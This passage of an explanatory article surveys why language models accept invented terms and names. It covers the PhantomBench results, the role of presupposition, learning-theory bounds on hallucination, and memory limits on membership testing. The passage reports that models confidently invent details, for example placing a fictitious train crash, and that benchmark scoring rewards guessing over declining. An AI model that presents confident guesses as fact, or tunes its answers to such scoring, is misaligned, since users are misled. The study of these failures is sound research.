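Someone who sees the made-up term *entermolecule chemistry* might ask a chatbot whether it exists or, more naturally, what it means. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, wrongly accepted 6.3% of such terms when asked whether they exist and 41.6% when asked what they mean. These figures come from *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tested 23 models, drawing on 62,411 invented terms and names.

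### How PhantomBench invents its items

Jung and Gonen built the items from parts of real ones. They took terms from medical, scientific and legal vocabularies and replaced half the words in each with words from other terms or with blended words. For example, they blended *enteric* and *macromolecule* into *entermolecule*, which they used to turn *nuclear chemistry* into *entermolecule chemistry*. They made names of events, places and creative works by joining a common phrase, such as *Battle for*, to a rarer word from the same category, such as *Wagner*.

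Jung and Gonen then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that occurred there even once, which removed 28.3% of the 109,573 candidates. They also limited how often one pattern could recur among the names, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as an abstention or a false acceptance. Expressing doubt, asking for context and suggesting that the user meant something else all counted as abstention. Any other answer counted as a false acceptance, as when Gemma 3 12B placed the invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. In a check on 120 answers, Gemini's labels agreed with human annotators' labels at least as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

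### Asking whether and asking what

Six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered four types of question about every item. On average, they wrongly accepted 16.2% of items when asked whether the item exists, 22.0% when asked for a date, 28.7% when asked for a place and 33.4% when asked for a meaning. Gemma 3 12B accounts for much of these errors, since it wrongly accepted 87% of items when asked for a meaning. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for existence, 11.1% for dates, 17.7% for places and 22.8% for meanings.

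Google's commercial Gemini models answered questions about a smaller set of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. The table shows false acceptances for the terms:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 27.6% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
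| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Jung and Gonen attribute the contrast to *presupposition*, what the person asking a question takes for granted. "Who is the king of France now?", an example from *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), presupposes that France has a king. "What does *entermolecule chemistry* mean?" presupposes that the term exists, so a correct reply has to reject the question.

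Models may accept an invented item more often when asked what it means than when asked whether it exists. In ordinary text, people mostly ask what a term means when the term is real, so a definition usually follows, whereas a question about existence often gets a "no". Post-training may add to the effect if it rewards guessing.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) gives evidence that the error rate depends on how a question is put. It tested models with questions that presupposed false or only partly true claims, at five levels of strength. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% at the weakest level to 36.5% at the strongest. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7% to 15.5%.

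But presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When did *entermolecule chemistry* first emerge?" also takes the term's existence for granted, but four of the six open models accepted no more terms when asked for a date than when asked whether the term exists. Llama 3.1 8B accepted far fewer. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows many plausible answers, while a date question allows few. Questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other terms also allow many, and they too produced more false acceptances than questions about dates and places.

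The parts of an invented term can also suggest a meaning. In the medical item *levamisole dermatitis*, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so anybody with some medical knowledge can work out what the phrase would mean, but nothing in it suggests a year. A model that explains the phrase is interpreting it from its parts, as listeners do with *pre-Trump*. The judge counted an openly tentative guess as abstention, but a confident one as an error, even if it was sensible.

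Models seem more likely to accept an invented term with familiar parts, both when asked what it means and when asked if it exists. The six open models accepted 47% of invented disease terms such as *hemophilia lymphoma* when asked for the meaning, and 22% when asked whether they exist. For a medical set that includes blends such as *Clutterine* and *Airsicol*, they accepted 22% and 10%.

The low error rate for existence questions suggests that models might make fewer errors if they listed what a question presupposes and checked each point before answering. However, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checks like these make models worse at answering questions in general.

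### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Larger models did not consistently do better. Averaged over all four question types, for terms and names, Qwen 3's false acceptance rate fell from 21.4% with 1.7 billion parameters to 7.0% with 14 billion, then rose to 18.3% with 32 billion. The initial fall agrees with what Djire and colleagues found for package names, comparing models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Llama's rate rose from 8.2% with 8 billion parameters to 21.7% with 70 billion, although the two models also come from different releases. Jung and Gonen did not compare sizes on real items, so the largest models may just answer more questions of every kind.

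*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found that increasing model size helped little. The study tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Training models to reason step by step before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average.

The two reasoning models in PhantomBench fit this pattern. GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason briefly, accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they exist, but 55% when asked what they mean. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9% and 67%. The test includes no non-reasoning counterpart of either model, so they can only be compared with models that differ in more than reasoning.

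However, more reasoning by the same model seems to help. When asked about meaning, GPT-OSS accepted 41% of terms at its medium setting, compared with 55% with less reasoning. The 41% excludes the fifth of questions on which the model ran out of space before answering. If it had wrongly accepted all of those terms, the rate would have been 53%. It finished only a quarter of the questions about places, too few to support any conclusion. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turning reasoning on raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy at the highest degree of presupposition from 36.5% to 55.2%.

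These results are compatible if training for reasoning makes a model more likely to answer, while the reasoning itself helps it detect false presuppositions. But a model may detect a false presupposition and still answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

Three models with specialised training accepted more invented items than their general counterparts, and one accepted fewer. BioMistral accepted 76% of invented medical terms, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model. The legal model SaulLM accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral. Meditron3 also accepted more invented drugs than the general model it came from. MedGemma, a medical model, was the exception. It accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma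 model of the same size, which had the most room for improvement.

### Rare items and invented ones

To find out whether models abstain only on invented items, Jung and Gonen also asked about real ones. They called an item common if it occurred at least 500 times in Dolma and rare if it occurred at most 15 times. They calculated abstention rates for eight models, separately for each question type and for terms and names, which gave 64 comparisons. Where models abstained more on invented items, they also tended to abstain more on rare ones (a correlation of 0.777). The correlation with common items was only 0.306.

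The models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented items. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a different item and guessing from the parts of the name. In the median model, about 9% of the abstentions on invented items would have to change category to match the mix for rare items, compared with 43% to match the mix for common items.

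Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented items as a stand-in for rare ones, which are hard to test because few people can check the answers. This similarity is a problem for a closed inventory, because many of its members are obscure. If a model treats obscure packages much like invented ones, making it more cautious will also make it reject real packages. One theory attributes this trade-off to limited memory. The correlation still allows some selectivity, because one rate can stay well above the other even as they rise and fall together.

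Most of the models abstained more often on invented items than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented items (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than the other models on common items, so part of their success comes from general caution. Asking directly whether an item exists may also encourage this caution, because it raises the possibility that the item is fake.

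Some abstentions on common items are not errors. If a user asks where a well-known scientific term "was discovered", a model may rightly answer that the term has no place of discovery. Models accepted the item as real but declined to supply the detail much more often for common items than for invented ones. Counting these replies as false rejections makes the models look less selective than they are.

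An answer that abstains can also make false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such answers by hand and found false claims about related things in 11 of them (17%).

### Is a phrase that nobody has written non-existent?

PhantomBench treats an item as non-existent if it does not occur in Dolma, whose documents go up to 2023. To test this assumption, Jung and Gonen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search, and the model flagged 104 of 2,260 items (4.6%) as existing.

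The number of rare matches in Dolma gives a similar figure. Among the discarded candidates, 3,402 occurred exactly once and 1,895 exactly twice. A standard estimate of how many types a sample has missed is n₁²/2n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types that occur once and twice. By this estimate, about 3,050 of the candidates that passed the search, or 4%, are phrases that people use but Dolma lacks.

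Spelling variants of real items may cause some further errors. The supposedly invented *constantflow element*, for example, means the same as *constant flow element*. Jung and Gonen found variants in Dolma for 6.9% of the items they checked, but some of these had a different meaning, such as *vibration coefficients* for *vibratory coefficients*. Removing the items with variants changed no rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, and removing those flagged by the search changed none by more than 1.2. Real items in the test therefore don't explain most of the false acceptances.

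A more serious limitation is that most of these items don't come from closed lists. No authority decides whether *levamisole dermatitis* is a medical term, and a doctor could start using it tomorrow. It is closer to an accidental gap in a language than to section 1052 of Title 18. Some of the names are better examples, since official records show which elections took place, but the method also produces odd names such as *Polish Amarante municipal election*.

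Two people rated the invented names as less specific than rare real ones (2.6 compared with 3.6 on a five-point scale). They rated the invented names about as plausible as real ones, but this is weak evidence because they hardly agreed with each other on plausibility and the comparison included only ten real names.

Models may make more errors on more plausible items. Across seven open models, false acceptances were somewhat more common for items that a language model assigned a higher probability (a correlation of 0.19) and for items that more closely resembled the real ones they came from (0.21). A name like `@ember/service` is highly plausible by both measures, so PhantomBench's averages could underestimate the error rate for such names.

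### How often the newest models guess

The leading models of late 2026 are not among those that Jung and Gonen tested, but a related test covers them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models give a wrong answer to a factual question when they could have declined. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. What the company calls the hallucination rate is

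wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

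These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right. The company also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, from which the approximate division of all answers follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
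| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

The models in this table that guess most also know most. Fable 5.1's guessing rate is about six times Carbon's, but it gives only four or five times as many wrong answers because it knows more of the answers. But more knowledge need not bring more guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy.

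A model with a high guessing rate can still avoid inventing members of a closed list. Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 statute sections it cited in the Thai test. It chose which sections to cite, so it could keep to those it remembered, whereas a factual question determines what the model has to recall. A user who asks what a non-existent section provides also determines the item, and assumes that it exists, so the Thai result does not show how Fable 5.1 would answer.

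## Can a learner find the edge of a list from its members alone?

The error rates so far come from particular models, and better training could lower them. Learning theory studies what any learner could work out from a list's members without being told what is not on the list. In 1967, E. Mark Gold showed that a learner that knows its examples come from some finite list can eventually settle on the right one. He also showed that no method works in every case if the learner must also allow for one infinite pattern that includes all the lists.

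### Gold's theorem

In this theory, a *language* is any set of strings. A closed inventory is a finite language, and all conceivable names that begin with `@ember/` form an infinite one. The learner receives examples from one language, in any order and with repetitions, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses the language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

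Finite languages are easy to learn, as Johnson explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004). The learner always guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen. Once every member has appeared, the guess stays correct. The learner can never confirm that it has reached this point, because the next example could always be new.

Now suppose that the open pattern is also possible. Put all conceivable `@ember/` names in some order. For any learner, an opponent can then build a sequence of examples that defeats it:

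1. The opponent repeats the first name until the learner guesses the list that contains only this name.
2. The opponent adds the second name and repeats both until the learner guesses the two-name list.
3. The opponent continues in the same way with the third name, the fourth and so on.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it has failed to identify the finite list used at that stage. If it passes every stage, the opponent has shown it every name that fits the pattern, so the correct answer is the open pattern. But the learner never settles on that answer, because it changes its guess infinitely often.

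A learner that accepts only the names it has seen is right about every closed list but never recognises an open pattern, such as English nouns in *-ness*. If it instead switches to the open pattern after 50 names, it is wrong about a list that contains only those 50. Later examples can't correct the error, because every member of the list also fits the pattern.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify from their members alone. Each language in the class needs a finite set of telltale examples that no smaller language in the class also contains. A finite list can serve as its own telltale set, but an open pattern has no such set because any finite set of its names could also be a complete list.

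A learner can't get around the theorem by treating absence as evidence because, as Johnson points out, the theorem covers all learners, including those that abandon a rule when its predictions fail. But the theorem requires a learner to succeed on every possible sequence of examples, however strange, with no time limit. Johnson thinks these conditions are too unrealistic for the theorem to tell us much about how children learn.

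A learner can do better if it knows something about how the examples arise. Suppose it has seen 1,000 mentions of 20 names. If all members are equally common, the chance that it has missed a 21st is less than one in a billion billion. But if the missing member accounts for only one mention in 10,000, the chance is 90%. Most packages in a registry are rarely mentioned, so a model learning the registry is closer to the second case.

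### Producing new strings without identifying the language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required the learner only to produce new strings that belong to the language, not to name the language. They proved that a single method eventually succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, including collections for which Gold's theorem rules out identification.

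One of their examples uses numbers at regular intervals. A learner that has seen 5 and 8 can't tell whether the sequence has a first number or extends downwards forever, and seeing more of its numbers will never change that. But 11, 14 and 17 belong to the sequence either way, so the learner can safely produce them.

In the general case, the learner orders the candidate languages and discards any that lack an example it has seen. It calls a remaining candidate *critical* if every remaining candidate before it in the order contains it. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier candidate that lacks one of its strings is discarded when that string appears. From then on, any critical candidate further down the order contains only strings from the true language. At each step, the learner looks a little further down the order and produces a new string from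 the last critical candidate it finds. After some point all its strings are correct, although it never learns which candidate is the true language.

The result fits the way speakers coin words like *dingbattiness*, but it does not extend to closed lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require infinite languages because a finite one runs out of new strings. Once a learner has seen every package in a registry, any new name it produces is wrong.

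Even for infinite languages, a learner that avoids invalid strings may produce strings from an ever narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output, and they compare the learner's early mistakes to hallucination. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) examined their question of whether every method must trade coverage against correctness. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) answered it for a large family of models, showing that any of them that generalise beyond their training data either produce invalid strings or miss part of the language.

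A model that repeats only the package names it has seen from a registry never invents one, but it also never mentions the obscure packages missing from its training data. It could name those only by guessing.

### What labelled non-members add

A separate program could perhaps check a model's output. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees the members of a language one by one and can test whether the model would produce any given string. The detector must eventually decide correctly whether the model ever produces a string outside the language. They proved that a detector can do this from members alone only for collections of languages that a learner can identify.

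If such a detector existed, a learner could treat each candidate language as a model and run the detector on it. The learner would reject any candidate that lacks a member once that member appeared in the examples. A candidate that is too large would never conflict with the examples, but the detector would eventually flag it as hallucinating. The first candidate to pass both tests would be the true language, so the learner would have identified it.

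Labelled non-members remove the difficulty. If the detector eventually receives every possible string, labelled as a member or non-member, it only has to check whether the model produces any string labelled as a non-member. This works for every countable collection of languages. Gold had already found that such labels greatly enlarge the range of languages a learner can identify.

The theorem doesn't specify how many labels a detector needs, and Karbasi and colleagues leave that question open. There are so many possible strings that the right label could take very long to appear. With a registry, a program can look up any name at once, without waiting. Ordinary text contains hardly any such labels, so a model that learns only from text is much closer to the case without them.

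### A lower bound on invention

Gold's theorem implies that a learner must sometimes fail, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Kalai and Vempala derived one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch on a particular day, and where. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that the facts in it don't indicate which other statements of this kind are true.

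Their main assumption is that the model is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in real text. The argument then has three steps:

1. Some of the facts in future text will be new. By the Good–Turing estimate, their share is about equal to the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once.
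2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. It could blur the figures by giving seen and unseen statements the same probability, but there are so many more unseen ones that this makes little difference.
3. The model can't tell true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true. Nearly all the probability from step 2 therefore goes to false statements.

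With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, this gives

invention rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose that n is 10 million, that 20% of the examples state a fact that occurs only once, and that there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0022, so a perfectly calibrated model invents at least 19.7% of the facts it states.

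In general, the bound cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe an almost perfectly calibrated model whose rate of invented facts is no higher than the share of facts seen only once in training. So there is no statistical reason for a model to invent facts of a kind that usually appears several times. Kalai and Vempala expected references to books and articles to be of this kind, since authors publicise their work. Models still invent such references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

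For a closed list, the bound shrinks as training text accumulates. In the earlier example of a million names that follow Zipf's law, the share of new names falls to practically zero by 100 million mentions. The bound also requires non-members to far outnumber members. If 20% of facts are seen once, the bound is uninformative unless there are more than 1,500 falsehoods for every fact. It is useless for the section numbers of a law, because nearly every guess matches a real section.

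Kalai and Vempala also assume that unseen statements are, on average, equally probable. They prove a version without this assumption, but its correction term grows with the amount of training text. In the example with 10 million facts, that term would subtract 3,000 instead of 0.0003. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version becomes vacuous when the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

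### From sorting to writing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of all kinds by comparing two tasks. In one, a model writes strings. In the other, it sorts strings into valid and invalid ones, where half come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if it accepts a string whose probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates are related by

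rate of invalid output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid strings, and δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

Consider an imaginary registry with 1,000 members and 100,000 plausible non-members, so that the cutoff is 1/100,000. Suppose the model accepts 4% of the non-members and rejects obscure members that account for 10% of all mentions. Its sorting error is the average of the two, 7%. If δ is zero, its output must contain at least 13% non-members, for two reasons:

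- Each of the 4,000 accepted non-members has a probability above 1/100,000, which makes more than 4% in total.
- Strings below the cutoff have a total probability of 10%, as they do in the training distribution. Even if all 1,000 members were below it, they could take up only 1%. The other 9% goes to non-members.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If the accepted strings had too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve the model's predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes.

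Probability cutoffs did no better than chance on the hardest pairs of real and invented words, and by this theorem, errors in sorting valid items from invalid ones lead to invalid output. But the theorem draws its non-members at random, so most would be easier to reject than those invented words. It also concerns the probabilities a model assigns, not its answers when asked whether an item is valid, so a model can invent package names and still recognise most of them as invalid.

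Sorting errors can have several causes. One is that there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays. For such facts, the theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In other cases, the model is badly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one.

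### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave at most partial credit. SWE-bench, one of the nine, tests software that models have repaired. A repair that fails because it imports a non-existent package scores the same as no repair.

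They propose that each question should state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is equivalent to a target of 50%.

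The evidence for this explanation is a survey of benchmarks and a calculation, not an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the effect on models. OpenAI greatly reduced the guessing rate between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which shows that developers can change this behaviour, but not that test scores caused it.

### Objections to the bounds

The bounds depend on calibration, and a model need not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know", but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, but post-training can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bounds therefore apply mainly to pretrained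 models, while the measured error rates mostly come from post-trained ones. Researchers can't easily correct for the difference, because Kalai and Vempala's kind of miscalibration is impractical to measure for many models.

Unlike arbitrary facts, members of a real list also share patterns. These patterns can help a model correctly guess the name of a package it has never seen, but they also concentrate its errors on the most plausible non-members. If a model treated all unseen names as equally likely, it would rarely invent the same one twice, because there are so many. Yet many invented package names recur when researchers repeat a question, and different models often invent the same ones. The bound gives little information about these errors, which depend more on how a model extends patterns than on how many names it has seen only once.

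Kalai and Vempala ask how inventing a book title differs from writing an inequality such as 17 < 124398 if nobody has written either before. People know that they can make up new inequalities but not new titles of existing books. A model could likewise learn that it can't make up names of existing packages by reading text that explains what a registry is, without seeing any labelled non-members. That knowledge would rule out the open pattern that prevents learning in Gold's theorem. The model still wouldn't know which unseen names are real, but it could decline to use any of them.

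In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) analyse a similar case in which every fact the model has not seen counts as false. A model can then be informative without inventing anything if it has enough memory to distinguish the facts it has seen from everything else.

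## How much memory does it take to reject non-members?

In what computer scientists call *membership testing*, a program stores some information about a list and later uses it to decide whether any given item is on the list. The program will make mistakes if it has less than a certain amount of memory.

### The price of an exact list

Suppose that n members lie at random among u plausible strings. The number of possible lists is then "u choose n", the number of ways to pick n strings out of u. A program that can store any of these lists without error has to tell them all apart, which takes

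log₂ (u choose n) bits

PyPI, for example, has about 857,000 package names. Nobody knows how many plausible names there are, but if there are a trillion (10¹²), storing the exact list takes at least 21.6 bits per name, or 2.3 megabytes in total. Numbering every plausible name and recording the members' numbers would take about 40 bits per name. The minimum is lower because the order of the names doesn't matter.

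The task becomes much cheaper if the program may accept some non-members. Imagine a numbered series of random sets, each containing 1% of all strings. A set contains any particular member with a probability of 1/100, and all n members with a probability of (1/100)ⁿ. A program that searches the series will find a set with all the members after about 100ⁿ attempts, and then it only has to store the number of that set. This takes n × log₂ 100 bits, or 6.6 bits per name. The search would take far too long in practice, but it shows how little memory is enough. In general, when members are rare, accepting all of them and a share e of the non-members takes about

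n × log₂(1/e) bits

Each additional bit per name halves the share of non-members that the program accepts:

| Non-members accepted | Share of all non-members | Bits per name | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 12.5% | 3 | 0.3 MB |
| 10 billion | 1% | 6.6 | 0.7 MB |
| 857,000 | 0.00009% | about 20 | 2.1 MB |
| none | 0% | 21.6 | 2.3 MB |

With a trillion possible non-members, a 1% error rate means accepting ten billion of them, nearly 12,000 for every real package. Reducing this to one per package takes almost as much memory as storing the exact list.

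### Bloom filters

In 1970, Burton Bloom described a practical way to save memory like this. A *Bloom filter* is a row of bits that all start at 0, and several *hash functions*, each of which turns any string into a seemingly random position in the row. To add a name, a program sets the bits at the name's positions to 1. To test a name, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the name is not on the list. If all are 1, the name is probably on the list, but other names may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore makes false acceptances but never false rejections. For a false acceptance rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per name, 44% more than the minimum.

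Google's Chrome browser used to check web addresses against a Bloom filter of malicious ones. It ran a full check only if the filter reported a match, so false matches did little harm. A language model that answers from memory has no second check.

Remembering facts about members can take less memory than recognising the members. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how well a model with limited memory can recall facts it has seen. With ten possible answers, such as ten software licences, each fact takes 3.3 bits. This figure assumes that the list of items with stored facts is already available. Storing the list as well takes another log₂ (u choose n) bits in total, or 21.6 bits per name in the PyPI example. A model that doesn't store the list could hold the licence of every package and still return one of the ten licences for a package that doesn't exist.

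### Trading one error for the other

Unlike a Bloom filter, a language model can also reject members. Guo and Li calculated the minimum memory for a program that wrongly rejects a share r of the members and wrongly accepts a share e of the non-members, again for lists whose members are rare:

bits per member = (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r)/e) + r × log₂(r/(1 − e))

If r is zero, this is the earlier formula, log₂(1/e). The table shows the lowest possible false acceptance rate for two amounts of memory:

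| Members wrongly rejected | Non-members accepted with 3 bits per member | With 6.6 bits per member |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.42% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.0025% |

With three bits per member, a model can reduce false acceptances to 0.4% only by rejecting half of the members. This limit applies to any method of making a yes-or-no decision, such as a cutoff on the model's probabilities or a series of checks that ends in a score. If a model already makes the best use of its memory, a stricter cutoff reduces false acceptances only by rejecting more members.

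A Bloom filter never rejects a member, and its size does not depend on the number of plausible strings. Guo and Li show that there is no reverse Bloom filter, which would never accept a non-member but could reject some members. A program that did this would need more memory as the number of plausible strings grew. For example, storing half of PyPI's names exactly takes 22.6 bits per stored name if there are a trillion plausible strings, and about 10 bits more per stored name if there are a thousand times as many.

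### Why a cutoff may not remove the errors

Guo and Li prove that hedging is not the best strategy for a language model with too little memory. A model that hedged would give doubtful strings a medium confidence, and a cutoff would then remove most of the errors. The proof assumes that the members lie at random among the plausible strings, that the model has seen every member in training, and that everything else is false.

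The model gives each string a confidence x between 0 and 1. Its penalty, the *log-loss*, is −ln x for a member and −ln(1 − x) for a non-member. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.1 if the string is a member and 2.3 if it is not. The argument then has four steps:

1. A model that remembers nothing about the list gives members and non-members the same mix of confidence values. Making the members' values different takes memory. The minimum number of bits per member is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two mixes. To calculate it, take each member's confidence value, divide the share of members with that value by the share of non-members with it, and average the base-2 logarithms of these ratios.
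2. If no non-member had the same confidence as the members, the ratio would be infinite, and so would the memory. Some non-members must therefore share the members' confidence.
3. Giving a non-member a confidence that no member has saves no memory. Such a non-member should get a confidence of 0, which carries no penalty.
4. The members should all have the same confidence, which the proof establishes with calculus. A share q of the non-members then has exactly this confidence, and all the others have 0. The ratio in step 1 is 1/q, so the memory needed is log₂(1/q) bits per member.

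With three bits per member, q is 1/8, so 12.5% of non-members get the same confidence as the members. No confidence cutoff can separate these non-members from the members. The percentage depends only on the number of bits per member. How heavily training penalises each kind of error affects only the level of confidence that the members and these non-members get.

Suppose training uses equal numbers of members and non-members. The group then contains one non-member for every eight members, so the best shared confidence is 8/9, or about 0.89. This is accurate for the training examples. But among all trillion strings in the package example, the group contains 125 billion non-members and only 857,000 members, so a randomly chosen string from it is almost certainly not a package.

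The theorem describes the best possible strategy for a very long list whose members are very rare. It does not show that training will find this strategy, so Guo and Li also ran experiments.

### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

In their main experiment, Guo and Li used 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the members. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters to give each string a confidence score. Every training step included all the members and an equal number of new non-members. As predicted, the transformers gave some non-members the same high confidence as the members, most clearly when the members' scores were close together.

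The researchers then compared the amount of information in each model's scores with the theoretical minimum needed to achieve that model's log-loss. The models were about 12% above this minimum. In further runs, the excess was 12 to 20% when members made up 0.3% or 3% of all strings, and 40 to 45% when they made up 30%. The theory therefore fits less well when members are common.

Putting more weight on recognising members made the models store less about each one. When members were 0.3% of all strings, the theoretical minimum memory needed to reach the models' log-loss was 1.61 bits per member with equal weights, and 1.31 bits when errors on members counted four times as much. According to the formula, these figures correspond to 33% and 40% of non-members being given the same confidence as members. Guo and Li therefore recommend training models with more emphasis on rejecting non-members.

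In a second experiment, they took Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and trained a small add-on to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books. The original parameters were left unchanged. The false ISBNs began with the same four digits as real ones and had a valid check digit. Across twelve runs, the models used 14 to 22% more memory than the minimum.

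The add-on stored only about 0.17 or 0.27 bits per trained parameter, depending on its size, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. In one run it stored 3.44 bits per ISBN. For an excess of 14 to 22%, the formula implies that 12 to 14% of the false ISBNs received the same confidence as the real ones.

These models had a great advantage over ordinary language models because they trained on as many labelled non-members as members. The experiments show that even with these labels, a model makes errors if it stores too little about each member. But the models only scored strings rather than writing them, so the results are weaker evidence of which names a model will produce.

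### Is there enough memory?

Researchers have estimated the total capacity of language models by training them on random data, which the models can only memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 for transformers that memorised random labels.

Even at the lower figure, a model with a billion parameters can store 98 megabytes. The exact list of PyPI names in the example would take 2.4% of that. If the 3,972 real emoji were scattered randomly among a billion plausible ones, the exact list would need less than 10 kilobytes, which about 100,000 parameters could store. Today's large models have many thousands of times more parameters than that, so a lack of total capacity cannot explain why they accept an emoji that doesn't exist.

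Models also don't make full use of what they have stored. Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues questioned could usually tell that package names they themselves had invented were not real. GPT-6 Astra guesses much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so unless Astra has more memory, Sol cannot have been at the theoretical limit.

### How training divides the memory

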